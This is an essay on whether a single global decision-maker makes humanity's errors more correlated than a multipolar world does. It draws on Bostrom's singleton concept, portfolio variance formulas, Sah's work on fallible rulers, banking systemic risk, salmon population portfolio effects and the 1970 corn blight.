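# Correlated Error Under a Single Global Decision-Maker and the Value of Independent Experiments

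## What a single global decision-maker is and how everyone could share its errors

About two hundred sovereign states make the largest political decisions, and no higher authority can overrule them all. Philosophers, economists and political theorists have long debated whether humanity would be better off with one. A single authority could stop wars between states and enforce rules that no state will keep alone, but its mistakes would affect everyone. When one of many governments wrecks its economy, its neighbours can carry on and learn from the mistake. Under a world government, there would be no other governments to do so. This worry differs from the more familiar ones about tyranny or lost national identity because it applies even to a well-meaning, freely elected world government.

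The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton," which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United Nations has neither power. The opposite arrangement is a multipolar world, with several top-level decision-makers, none of which can overrule the rest. A government of all the Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies nearby, because it would still have rivals within reach.

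Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. A singleton can also exist without a ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with the people who hold them, as a single agency. A moral code could also produce a singleton if its followers favoured one another so reliably that holdouts found it in their interest to join.

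A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, where many different people pursue unrelated goals and where the inhabitants or their representatives might set the goals of the whole. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, guaranteeing security and little else. LessWrong's short wiki entry *Singleton* adds that any forms of organisation a singleton allows would have to work within strict limits.

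The attraction of a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off. Bostrom lists four:

- arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war;
- a race to colonise space that would burn up resources everyone could have shared, an outcome the economist Robin Hanson had modelled;
- extreme inequality, if one state or group gained a decisive technological lead and used it against the rest;
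- evolutionary competition that slowly favours ways of life nobody would choose.

Having many decision-makers causes problems like the arms race and the space race, so any protection that separate states give against shared error comes with such problems. Bostrom also thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states to international bodies.

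### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom's main objection to a singleton is that when it goes bad, a whole civilisation does, though he grants that states can go bad too.

Dividing eggs among ten small baskets instead of one large one does not change how many break on average, if each basket is as likely to fall as the large one. It does make losing every egg at once much less likely, provided that the baskets do not all fall together. Spreading the eggs therefore helps only if losing everything at once is worse than the same average loss spread over many occasions. This is plausible for a civilisation, because survivors of a partial loss can send help, rebuild and learn, which nobody can do after a total loss. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* applies the same worry to artificial intelligence, arguing that if technological capability is concentrated in one place, a catastrophic accident there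 harms everyone.

Bostrom also argues that a bad singleton would have none of the correctives that other societies provide for a failing state. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology and scientific knowledge may filter in from abroad, and more successful societies may give its reformers or revolutionaries a model. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might keep a bad singleton in place forever.

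Several writers have discussed particular ways of correcting a government's errors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses emigration in its *cosmopolitan case against world government*, arguing that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), connects competition with the example of other societies. He argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it finds successors who will carry it on. While free countries exist, the regime must either expose those future leaders to outside influences, which weakens their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. Without free countries, it would no longer face that choice.

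The historical evidence on these claims is suggestive but hard to interpret. *Singleton*, a forum post subtitled "the risks and benefits of one world governments", asks whether the Eastern bloc regimes would have collapsed without the mass exodus of their populations, and whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France. It leaves both questions open. A commenter adds that a world government could hold elections, which are also a form of competition. The post also cites despotisms that improved from within, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, but both had foreign rivals, so neither shows how a regime behaves when there are no other countries. Long-isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan come closer, but none was a large modern democracy, so they are poor stand-ins too.

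These correctives are slow, and invasion counts as one only in a loose sense. They are also suited to contained failures, such as a bad land reform, whose harm stays within the society that made the mistake. Neighbours' good example does nothing to stop a spreading failure, such as an escaped pathogen.

Bostrom replies in a parenthetical remark that a good singleton might deliberately maintain "an internal ecology of different societies" to reduce the hazard. This is a weak defence against a tyrant, because the rulers most in need of correction would be the least likely to maintain that diversity. It is more useful to a well-meaning singleton that is wrong about something, because such a singleton has a reason to want its unknown mistakes found.

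### What it means for errors to go together

An error here is a decision that turns out worse than another one its makers could have taken. The fault can lie anywhere in the decision procedure, which runs from evidence to action and includes what people measure, who judges the results and by what standard. Better administration will not correct a faulty standard. Hanson makes this point in *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had long worried that a world government might rot or destroy civilisation through folly, but he now worries more about a more capable one with the wrong goal. If told to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents pleased, such a government might efficiently block every rival while humanity drifted in comfort toward extinction.

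Two errors are independent when learning that one occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. They are positively correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and negatively correlated when one party tends to be wrong where the other is right. Either kind of correlation can be weak or strong.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave an everyday example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers. The leading man and leading lady of a small touring theatre troupe each fall seriously ill only occasionally, but they tend to do so on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten, and bad food makes each actor ill eight times in ten. On other nights, each falls ill one time in ten for unrelated reasons.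 Each actor then misses 17 nights in a hundred. If the illnesses were independent, both would be missing on about three nights in a hundred. With the shared meals, both are missing on about seven.

The tainted food is a common cause, meaning a shared source that makes several failures happen together. If we already know whether the food was bad, we learn nothing more about one actor from the other's health. When both actors are ill on the same night, the chance that the food was to blame is about 88 percent, so one joint failure is not enough to establish a common cause without a repeated pattern.

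Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more components from a single shared cause, typically a common manufacturer, environment or maintenance routine. A spare pump protects a plant against a worn bearing in the main pump, but gives much less protection if the same technician miscalibrated both. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* says that such failures directly attack "the benefits of providing redundancy". The NRC also distinguishes between failures that share a cause and failures that happen in the same manner. This distinction applies to societies too, since one false economic theory might cause inflation in one country and empty shops in another.

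### Many authorities can make one mistake

The number of authorities and the correlation of their errors are therefore different quantities. A singleton has one final authority. A multipolar world has more than one, but we can't tell from that alone how alike their errors are.

Hanson collected cases of many governments adopting the same policies in *The World Forager Elite*, another Overcoming Bias post, written during the Covid-19 pandemic. By his account, the United States began with a sensible system of property rights in radio spectrum but abandoned it for political reasons, and nearly every other country copied the worse system and kept it for decades. Governments also converged on heavy regulation of aircraft and on rejecting human cloning, though many observers had expected China to allow it. Early in the pandemic, most public health authorities switched to lockdowns and masks within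 a short time. Hanson argues that elites around the world talk to one another and reach a consensus, and that regulators follow it because they get far more blame for a failure if they deviated from it.

Hanson overstates the uniformity. Sweden, for example, imposed no general lockdown in the spring of 2020. A more serious problem is that agreement doesn't show error, because governments that all adopt the best available policy look as alike as governments that all adopt a bad one. A reader of Hanson's post objected that rules in most industries drift toward best practice in this way. Hanson answers that the common policies often seem plainly wrong when examined, but that has to be judged case by case, and many experts would disagree with him. His examples do show that dozens of legally separate authorities can make the same choice, and if that choice is wrong, they all share the error. Elsewhere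 on Overcoming Bias, he goes further and claims that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have collapsed into one dominant elite culture. The World Values Survey gives some reason to doubt this, since countries' answers about values grew further apart between the 1980s and 2020.

Copying differs from a common cause as a source of correlation because one party's decision directly brings about another's. Foreign technology and the example of better-run societies can rescue a failing state only if people and ideas cross borders, but the same contact also spreads bad ideas. Ending contact would not solve the problem. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation, pointed out in *Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) that groups with no communication must each learn by their own trial and error, and that some will fail entirely. Groups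 therefore need enough contact to learn from one another, while staying separate enough to avoid copying each other's mistakes.

A small ruling group may also share errors, since people with similar backgrounds may miss many of the same mistakes. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people should hold power if humanity is to reach a near-best future, and its models give a number somewhere between ten thousand and a million. That figure assumes that the powerholders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living people do. Forethought calls this a major limitation, because a handful of people who seized power would probably be a close-knit group with similar backgrounds.

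### Three things that "diversity" can mean

People who recommend diversity as a protection against error may mean any of three arrangements, each of which protects against something different. A ministry that governs all fishing on a long coast can serve as the example.

**Diverse judges** can inform a single decision. The ministry asks several teams with different data and methods to propose a rule, then chooses one. Ostrom notes that redundant teams of designers have proved an advantage wherever a design process has a substantial chance of error. If the teams' errors differ, the ministry is less likely to choose a bad rule, but a bad rule would still harm every harbour on the coast.

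With **diverse policies**, different harbours fish under different rules at the same time. Ostrom observed that a single governing authority tends to change the rules for its whole jurisdiction at once, so one false assumption about how people will react can bring "a very large disaster". A central government can run pilot programmes, but usually to find the one set of rules that works best everywhere, so the variety ends when the pilots do. The ministry also remains the evaluator, deciding which experiments succeeded and which continue. If it counts the fish landed this year and ignores the breeding stock, it may pick the most destructive harbour as the most successful and impose that harbour's rules on the rest.

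**Diverse authorities** can keep their own rules when they think the central authority is wrong. A ministry, for example, cannot force a harbour to change its rule. Ostrom's preferred system, which she calls polycentric, provides part of this independence. It has many governing bodies at different scales, each largely independent within a limited scope. In the Maine lobster fishery, local "harbor gangs" control who may fish in each territory and enforce practices that vary along the coast, while state law protects small and egg-bearing lobsters. When stocks ran very low in the late 1920s, the state threatened to close the fishery. The state could therefore limit the gangs' independence, and in that instance the fishery recovered under that limit.

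A singleton can have as many judges and policies as it likes, but it would find it harder to create authorities that can refuse its decisions. By definition, it keeps the power to put down any threat to its supremacy, so a province can refuse only as long as the centre allows it. In a multipolar world, no one can take away a state's right to refuse. That right also lets states reject sound rules, such as a ban on dangerous pathogen research.

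The first question is whether having one decision-maker at the top makes errors more correlated and, if so, whether that makes them worse. The answer depends partly on how quickly protection fades as correlation rises, which a short formula gives exactly, and partly on how correlated the errors of separate states already are. The second question is whether a singleton could undo the damage by creating internal variation, meaning that it deliberately tries different policies or methods within its own domain. Bostrom supposes, in a bracketed remark, that it could. That depends largely on whether experiments that one authority designs, funds and judges can fail for different reasons.

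## How correlation limits the spreading of risk

Financial economists worked out how much spreading money over many investments protects an investor, building on *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952). One rule in circulation when the paper appeared was to spread money over all the securities with the highest expected return, on the theory that with enough of them the good and bad luck would cancel out. Markowitz objected that returns are too correlated for that. Someone who owns shares in sixty railways has less protection than someone who spreads the same money over railways, mines, utilities and factories, because whatever hurts one railway tends to hurt the others at the same time.

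Markowitz measured risk by variance, the average squared distance between an outcome and its expected value. The same measure applies to governments. If a hundred regions each choose an economic policy, the result for humanity is roughly the average of their results, and the variance of that average measures how much better or worse than expected it tends to be.

### What a hundred decisions are worth

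Suppose that n regions each make one bet of the same size. Each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes have correlation ρ. The variance of the total has a term for every region and a term for every ordered pair of regions. Each of the n regions contributes σ², and each of the n(n − 1) pairs contributes ρσ². Turning the total into an average divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

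When ρ is positive, we can think of each region's error as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The regions' own parts cancel more completely in the average as n grows. The shared part is the same everywhere and doesn't cancel, so the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many regions there are. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, calls this limit the "law of the average covariance".

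Negative correlation would reduce risk more than independence does, but a large group can't have much of it. Peters and Adamou (2015) note in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* that if ρ is the same for every pair in a group of n, it cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). Two regions can therefore offset each other perfectly, but among a hundred the lowest possible value is about −0.01.

Statisticians have a convenient way to express the loss from correlation. *Effective Sample Size* (2014) defines its subject as the number of independent observations that would give an estimate of the same precision. Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, apply the same idea to portfolios. An average of m independent bets has variance σ²/m. If we set that equal to the variance above and solve for m, we get the effective number:

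effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As the number of regions n grows, the effective number of independent regions approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between regions. With a hundred regions and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding another nine hundred regions would raise it only to 4.98.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 regions | 100 regions | 1,000 regions | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
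|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Correlation removes much of the benefit of diversification in real portfolios. Medo and his co-authors studied the thirty large American companies in the Dow Jones index between April 2004 and December 2007. The average correlation between their daily returns was 0.32, so the thirty stocks spread risk only as well as about 2.9 independent ones would. Comparing the variance of the index with that of a typical stock in it gave a separate estimate of 3.3. The effective number of independent stocks fell further during financial crises, when investors most needed the protection.

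The correlation of 0.2 for regions is only an illustration. We can estimate the correlation between two stocks from their past prices, but we have no comparable record of governments' errors. Some governments are also more alike than others. If a hundred states formed ten blocs, with identical errors inside each bloc and independent errors between blocs, they would spread risk exactly as well as ten independent states.

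An effective number of five, from a hundred regions, still removes four-fifths of the variance. Most of that reduction comes from the first few regions. At a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 60 percent of a single decision-maker's with two regions, 28 percent with ten, and 20.4 percent with two hundred. If correlation stayed the same, merging the world's states into ten large federations would lose little of this protection, but merging those ten into one would remove nearly all of it.

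Overestimating independence also does more harm than underestimating it. Medo and colleagues calculated how investors fare when they decide how much to stake using a wrong estimate of the correlation between bets. When the true correlation was 0.2, an investor who assumed zero staked too much and could lose wealth over time, while one who overestimated the correlation by a similar amount gave up only a little growth. Governments that took bolder risks because they wrongly expected to fail independently of one another would be making the first investor's mistake.

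### Ten regions and one ruinous policy

Variance weights good and bad surprises equally, but someone worried about world government cares mostly about the very worst outcome. Suppose ten regions must each adopt a new policy that has a 10 percent chance of ruining the region. One body could decide for all ten, in which case they succeed or fail together, or ten bodies could decide independently.

In an intermediate case, 3 of each region's 10 percentage points of risk come from a common cause that ruins every region when it occurs, such as a false economic theory that all ten governments believe. The remaining risk is local and independent.

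| | Expected share ruined | At least one region ruined | All ten ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten decide independently | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten decide, with a common cause | 10% | 54% | about 3% |

The expected damage is the same in every row. Independence makes a total loss almost impossible but some loss likely. If one ruined region could ruin the rest, the 65 percent chance of some loss would be the risk that matters, so the calculation supports division only when failures do not spread between regions.

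The common cause accounts for less than a third of each region's risk, yet it raises the chance of total ruin, shown in the last column, from 1 in 10 billion to about 3 in 100. Adding more regions would not help, because the 3 percent doesn't depend on how many there are. To match ten independent regions, a world government would have to cut its chance of a ruinous policy from 10 percent to 1 in 10 billion. Cutting it to 2 percent would be enough to make it less likely to lose everything than ten governments with a 3 percent chance of sharing a false theory.

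The effective number understates the chance that every region fails here. Any two regions in the last row have a correlation of about 0.28, so by the formula the ten are equivalent to about 2.9 independent regions. Three independent regions would all fail one time in a thousand, but these ten all fail thirty times in a thousand. The formula measures only the variance of the average outcome, which doesn't determine how often all the regions fail together.

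Suppose that the regions share a bad period about 29 percent of the time, during which each has an independent 35 percent chance of ruin, and that they are otherwise safe. Each region's risk is still 10 percent and the correlation is still 0.28, but the chance of losing all ten is now only about 1 in 125,000. Judging the risk of total loss therefore requires knowing what the common causes are and whether any of them is strong enough to ruin every region.

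### Rulers as investment managers

In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, the economist Raaj Sah (1991) applies this reasoning to political authority. He uses "preceptor" for anyone with significant authority over a society, including political leaders, planners and elite bureaucrats. The fewer preceptors a society has, the more centralised it is. All preceptors make mistakes, some more than others, and nobody can fully tell in advance who will make more. Their combined performance determines how much physical and human capital the society passes on to the next period.

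Sah compares preceptors to investment managers who each invest an equal share of a society's wealth independently. If the managers are drawn at random from the same pool and do as well with large sums as with small ones, future wealth has the same average however many managers there are, but it is more volatile when there are fewer. The extreme case is an absolute dictatorship, which may get a ruler like Lee Kuan Yew, whom many credit with Singapore's success, or one like Idi Amin, who devastated Uganda.

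Sah's prediction is about volatility, and economists have since tested it on countries' growth records. Sah does not claim that centralised and divided societies perform equally well on average in reality. The prediction depends mainly on the assumption that managers act independently. If they all trained at the same school, the variance formula for correlated errors applies, and adding more managers soon stops helping.

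Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, proved a related result about appointments. In their model, good bosses are more likely than bad ones to choose good managers, including their own successors. If a good boss chooses well 80 percent of the time and a bad boss 40 percent, then in the long run two-thirds of all managers are good, whether one boss fills every post or many bosses fill a few each. But with one boss, the managers' quality is correlated, because a bad boss tends to make many bad appointments at once.

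This correlation equals the square of the gap between the two success rates, which is 0.4² = 0.16 in the example. A very large number of officials appointed by one boss therefore spread risk about as well as six independent ones, provided that they make their own decisions. Sharing a boss correlates their errors much less than obeying the same order does, so a singleton that appointed its governors and then left them alone would lose less protection than one that wrote their policies for them.

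Sah also answers three traditional arguments for centralisation. One is that a central authority can coordinate. Lenin hoped that the whole of society would become "a single office and a single factory", and Soviet planners expected collective farms to gain from having one authority allocate machinery and set production. Sah replies that people coordinate by communicating, which garbles information and takes time, since many decisions have to wait for others. Coordination therefore has drawbacks, and a society can have too much of it, but they may still be outweighed by the benefits, which could be very large for something like preventing nuclear war.

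Sah responds to the argument from economies of scale by arguing that a country's later performance may collapse if its capital falls below a certain threshold. A country that loses its credit rating, for instance, has to shelve projects and pay far more to borrow, and the damage to its industries and banks can last for years. A centralised society is more likely to have a very bad period and so to fall below the threshold. One bad dictator can do enough harm in a few years to outweigh the savings from scale.

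The third argument is that a society with few rulers will choose them more carefully. Imperial China selected its officials by elaborate examinations for about two thousand years, and Britain recruited small, elite civil services to run its colonies. Sah points out that candidates learn to pass any examination with coaching, and that selection methods change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. Nobody can foresee which abilities will be needed, but a larger and more varied group of rulers is more likely to include people who have them.

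That last reply is persuasive, but it depends on variety among rulers, which numbers alone don't provide. A thousand officials who passed the same examination may all lack the same ability. A multipolar world would have this problem too if every state recruited its leaders from the same few universities.

### When the spread of outcomes matters

The examples of the ten regions and Sah's managers give no reason to dislike volatility in itself. As with the eggs in baskets, a chance of losing everything at once is no worse than smaller separate losses with the same average, if value adds up and every loss can be made up for. Markowitz likewise observed that an investor who cares only about expected return never has a reason to prefer a spread of investments to the single best one.

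Similarly, in moral theory, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) show in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare is indifferent between a risk that would kill people together and one that would kill the same expected number separately. Stefánsson explains in *Catastrophic Risk* that someone who maximises expected utility weighs a catastrophe by its badness multiplied by its probability. Anyone arguing against putting everything under one authority must therefore explain why losing all ten regions is more than ten times as bad as losing one.

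The three worlds lose the same amount on average in a single generation, but their long-run chances of survival can differ if total ruin is irreversible and survivors can rebuild what others have lost. Suppose that the ten regions face the 10 percent risk once in every generation, and that any survivors restore the ruined regions before the next. Under a single authority, the chance of lasting fifty generations is about half of one percent, because the first bad policy leaves nobody to rebuild. With ten independent regions, survival is practically certain. With the common cause, the chance is about 22 percent.

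In this example, the benefit of spreading risk comes from rebuilding. If nobody could resettle or help a ruined region, each region would have the same half-percent chance of lasting fifty generations under any of the arrangements, so the expected number of surviving regions would also be the same.

Dividing decisions among independent decision-makers can lower or raise the risk of collapse, depending on how many regional failures a civilisation can survive. If it collapses only when more than half of its ten regions fail, having ten independent decision-makers instead of one reduces the risk from 10 percent to about 1 in 7,000. If losing two regions is enough, the risk rises to 26 percent. Sah's argument rests on the assumption that the threshold is well above the losses a divided society has in an ordinary bad year. That is reasonable for a society with reserves, but less so for one in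 which every region depends on the others.

Volatility slows compounding growth even when it never ruins a society. A society that grows by half in one year and shrinks by half in the next ends with three-quarters of what it started with, although its average yearly change was zero. In the model that Peters and Adamou use, growth averages μ with standard deviation σ, and a society on its own has a long-run growth rate of μ − σ²/2. If very many societies pool their resources after every period and share them equally, the rate rises to μ − ρσ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between any two societies' growth.

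With average growth of 5 percent, a standard deviation of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.2, a lone society grows at 3 percent and the pooled societies at 4.6 percent. A singleton that made one decision for everyone would also get 3 percent, so it would have to raise average growth by 1.6 percentage points a year to match the pooled societies. Moderate correlation does much less harm here than in the case of total ruin, since pooling still provides four-fifths of the possible gain.

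But this benefit depends on sharing as well as on separate decisions. States that keep their own gains and bear their own losses each grow at 3 percent in the long run, the same rate as the singleton. Sovereign states share very little of their income with one another. A federation that left policy to its members and redistributed income among them could get more of the benefit, though Peters and Adamou leave out the cost of running such a system.

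People may be averse to risk, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average for less variation. How much this favours divided authority depends on how successes combine. Sah and Stiglitz find that centralisation lowers expected output when each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and raises it when each adds more. The second case arises when every part has to work. If ten regions each need a section of one sea wall, and each builder has a 10 percent chance of building it wrong, ten independent builders produce a sound wall 35 percent of the time. A single builder using one design throughout does so 90 percent of the time.

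Some moral considerations favour a shared fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which one. He thought they should all take the same plane, because each person's chance of survival is the same either way and flying together almost removes the prospect of bereavement. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, fly separately, because the country needs one of them to survive. The argument for divided authority depends on humanity being more like the government than the family, which seems right wherever survivors could carry on what the others began.

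Surveys offer little support for a general aversion to concentrated deaths. Rheinberger and Treich list nineteen results from studies that asked people to choose between such risks. People leaned towards the option with the greater chance of many deaths at once in thirteen of them, and towards the other option in only three. But the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than a thousand deaths. Small changes in wording could also reverse the answers. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease threatening 600 people, 78 percent chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, while 72 percent chose the certain option when it described them as lives saved. We can't use such unstable answers to settle how much worse it would be to lose a whole civilisation than a tenth of one.

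### Safer one by one, likelier to fail together

Separate decision-makers can also create correlation when each tries to reduce its own risk. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem in models of banking. A bank is less likely to fail if it spreads its money over several kinds of asset. But if many banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same portfolio, and any loss large enough to make one bank fail will make them all fail.

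In a simple example, two banks can invest in housing and farming, and each bank fails if it loses more than 20 percent of its money. Each sector has an 8 percent chance of an ordinary slump, which destroys 30 percent of the money invested there, and a 2 percent chance of a severe one, which destroys 50 percent. If one bank puts everything into housing and the other puts everything into farming, each has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 percent.

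Now suppose both banks split their money equally between the sectors. An ordinary slump in one sector costs them 15 percent, which they survive. They fail if either sector has a severe slump or both slump at once, which has a 4.6 percent chance of happening. Each bank has cut its risk by more than half, but they now always fail together, so the chance of losing both has risen from 1 percent to 4.6 percent.

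Whether the change is harmful depends again on how losses add up. The expected number of failures has fallen by more than half, which is an improvement if two failures are only twice as bad as one. In this example, specialising is better for the banks only if a double failure costs more than five times as much as a single one. Beale and colleagues argue that economic disruption does tend to grow disproportionately as more banks fail. In their models, the expected cost to the whole system depends largely on how much risk the banks take and how different their holdings are. They suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways, so that each holds a mixture but no two hold the same one.

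International rules may have made banks more alike. The Basel Accords are agreements among governments on matters such as how much capital banks must hold against possible losses. *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* argues that these common rules encouraged banks around the world to follow broadly similar strategies, so that the regulators' errors contributed to a global financial crisis. By agreeing to the rules, many sovereign states had in effect adopted a single decision procedure. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that banks also have their own reason to take the same risks as their competitors, because governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together.

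States that all copy the best available mix of policies are in the same position as the two diversified banks. Suppose every government adopts what experts identify as the safest combination of energy sources, or the soundest way to regulate new drugs. Each country, considered alone, is then safer than before. But if the experts overlooked something, every country has the same weakness. This shared risk would be no greater if a world government imposed the best mix everywhere than if two hundred states each chose it freely.

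The states would also find it hard to correct this themselves. In the banking example, each bank must accept a 10 percent risk of failure instead of 4.6 percent so that the two are less likely to fail together. Few governments would more than double their own country's risk for the sake of the rest of the world, and their voters would have good reason to object. An authority above them could assign different mixes to different regions and compensate those given the riskier ones. In that respect, a singleton that wanted variety could do better than independent states that each sensibly look after themselves.

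## What ecology and crop failures show about uniform populations

Nobody has a long record of governments' errors, but biologists and farm agencies have tracked fish numbers and crop harvests for decades, in both varied and nearly uniform populations. The data support the variance formula for spreading risk. They also suggest that some threats get worse because a population is uniform, a danger the formula leaves out.

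### Different responses to the same weather

Ecologists call their version of diversification the insurance hypothesis, and Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau gave it a mathematical form in 1999. When conditions become unfavorable for the dominant species, others that had seemed redundant may become more abundant and partly offset the loss, as *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* explains.

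Suppose one grass yields 10 tonnes a hectare in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while another yields 3 in a wet year and 7 in a dry one. If wet and dry years are equally common, a meadow of the first grass alone averages 6 tonnes but varies between 2 and 10. A meadow that always holds half of each averages 5.5 and stays between 4.5 and 6.5. If the better-suited grass could take over the whole meadow each year, the yield would be 10 in wet years and 7 in dry ones, for an average of 8.5.

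In Yachi and Loreau's model, diversity made productivity steadier and could also raise its average. In the meadow, the average rises only when growth shifts towards whichever grass is doing well. The fixed mixture is steadier than the better single grass but yields less. Regions that kept their different policies regardless of the results would resemble the fixed mixture.

The number of species matters less than how differently they respond to changing conditions. Ten grass species that all wither without rain give no protection against drought. *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, a study of pastures, describes differences in response, or "response diversity", as a requirement for any insurance effect.

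### Salmon that rise and fall together

Sockeye salmon usually return from the ocean to breed where they hatched, so each population adapts to its own stream or lake. In Bristol Bay, Alaska, sockeye in streams less than a mile apart differ genetically, according to Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks*. *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues, 2010) analysed more than fifty years of returns to the bay. It calculated that if the bay held one uniform population instead of several hundred distinct ones, the total return would vary 2.2 times as much and managers would have to close the fishery ten times as often.

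About five fully independent populations of equal size would give the same 2.2-fold reduction. The several hundred populations therefore have an effective number of only about five, which is still enough to make closures rare.

This protection may come with slower growth in the short term. In *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010) studied nine of the bay's sockeye populations, whose members spend varying lengths of time in fresh water and at sea. The more varied populations grew more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods. Someone comparing the populations after one generation might have preferred the less varied ones.

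California's Central Valley offers a contrast. Dams cut its Chinook salmon off from many of their breeding grounds, and five hatcheries now raise young fish to replace some of the loss. In spring 2008, managers expected so few adults to return that they closed the fishery for the first time in its 157-year history. Carlson and Satterthwaite, in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, examined returns to nine of the valley's rivers from 1957 to 2008.

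Variability in returns, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged 0.71 for single rivers in the Sacramento basin and was 0.44 for the five rivers together, a reduction of 38 percent. Five independent rivers of equal size would have reduced it by 55 percent. Adding the four rivers of the San Joaquin basin lowered the figure only to 0.43, because the Sacramento's returns were typically about ten times as large. A world with one very large state and many small ones would have the same weakness, since the large state's errors would dominate the total however independent the others were.

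Carlson and Satterthwaite also found that the rivers' returns were more strongly correlated in the last 25 years of the record than in the first 25. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, report a similar change in the Snake River basin of Oregon, Washington and Idaho, where more than 90 percent of Chinook populations became more synchronized with one another over forty years. They found no such general change among Bristol Bay's sockeye.

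In both places, the populations rose and fell more closely together as hatchery activity grew. But the Snake River gained large dams during the same decades, so Moore and his co-authors could not separate the two influences. In *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America*, Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues found that salmon returns were less reliable in more heavily developed river basins, but they say they cannot tell whether development is the cause. Hatcheries might even steady a damaged river's returns, since conditions in the river affect hatchery fish less.

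Griffiths and colleagues attribute 87 percent of the variance in Snake River returns to populations rising and falling together, compared with 45 percent in Bristol Bay. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because splitting a river's fish into more populations raises the percentage even if the fish behave exactly as before. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of equal populations, the shared portion of the variance would be 44 percent for five populations and 79 percent for twenty.

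The best evidence about hatcheries comes from a follow-up study of the Central Valley, Satterthwaite and Carlson's *Weakening portfolio effect strength in a hatchery-supplemented Chinook salmon population complex*. It found that the rivers' salmon populations became more synchronized as hatcheries released more fish into the San Francisco estuary. Trucks carry many young hatchery fish there, which spares them a dangerous journey downstream but seems to prevent them from learning the way home. Normally 3 to 5 percent of salmon stray into other rivers to breed, but as many as 80 percent of trucked fish may do so. The increase in synchrony did not coincide with a rise in the variability of the North Pacific. The study also found no simultaneous increase in the nearby Klamath–Trinity system, where hatcheries release nearly all their fish on site.

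This makes trucking a likely contributor, but it is still one comparison between two river systems, and nobody assigned the release methods at random. If trucking did contribute, hatchery managers weakened the valley's protection through a measure meant to keep more fish alive. Each truckload did help the fish on board, and the harm would have shown only in how closely the rivers' fish populations rose and fell together.

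### The corn blight of 1970

Uniformity developed over decades in the salmon studies, but American corn breeders introduced it deliberately to make hybrid seed easier to produce. To produce this seed, a company grows two lines of corn side by side and must stop one of them from fertilising itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the pollen. Breeders then found a line with a gene that makes the pollen sterile. The gene is in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, so breeders could add it to many varieties without changing most of their other genes.

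Seed companies adopted this "Texas" or T cytoplasm widely from the early 1960s. By 1970, between 85 and 90 percent of American corn contained it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, written shortly after the epidemic. When they adopted it, the companies did not know that the same gene made plants unusually vulnerable to one form of southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that had been a minor problem in the United States.

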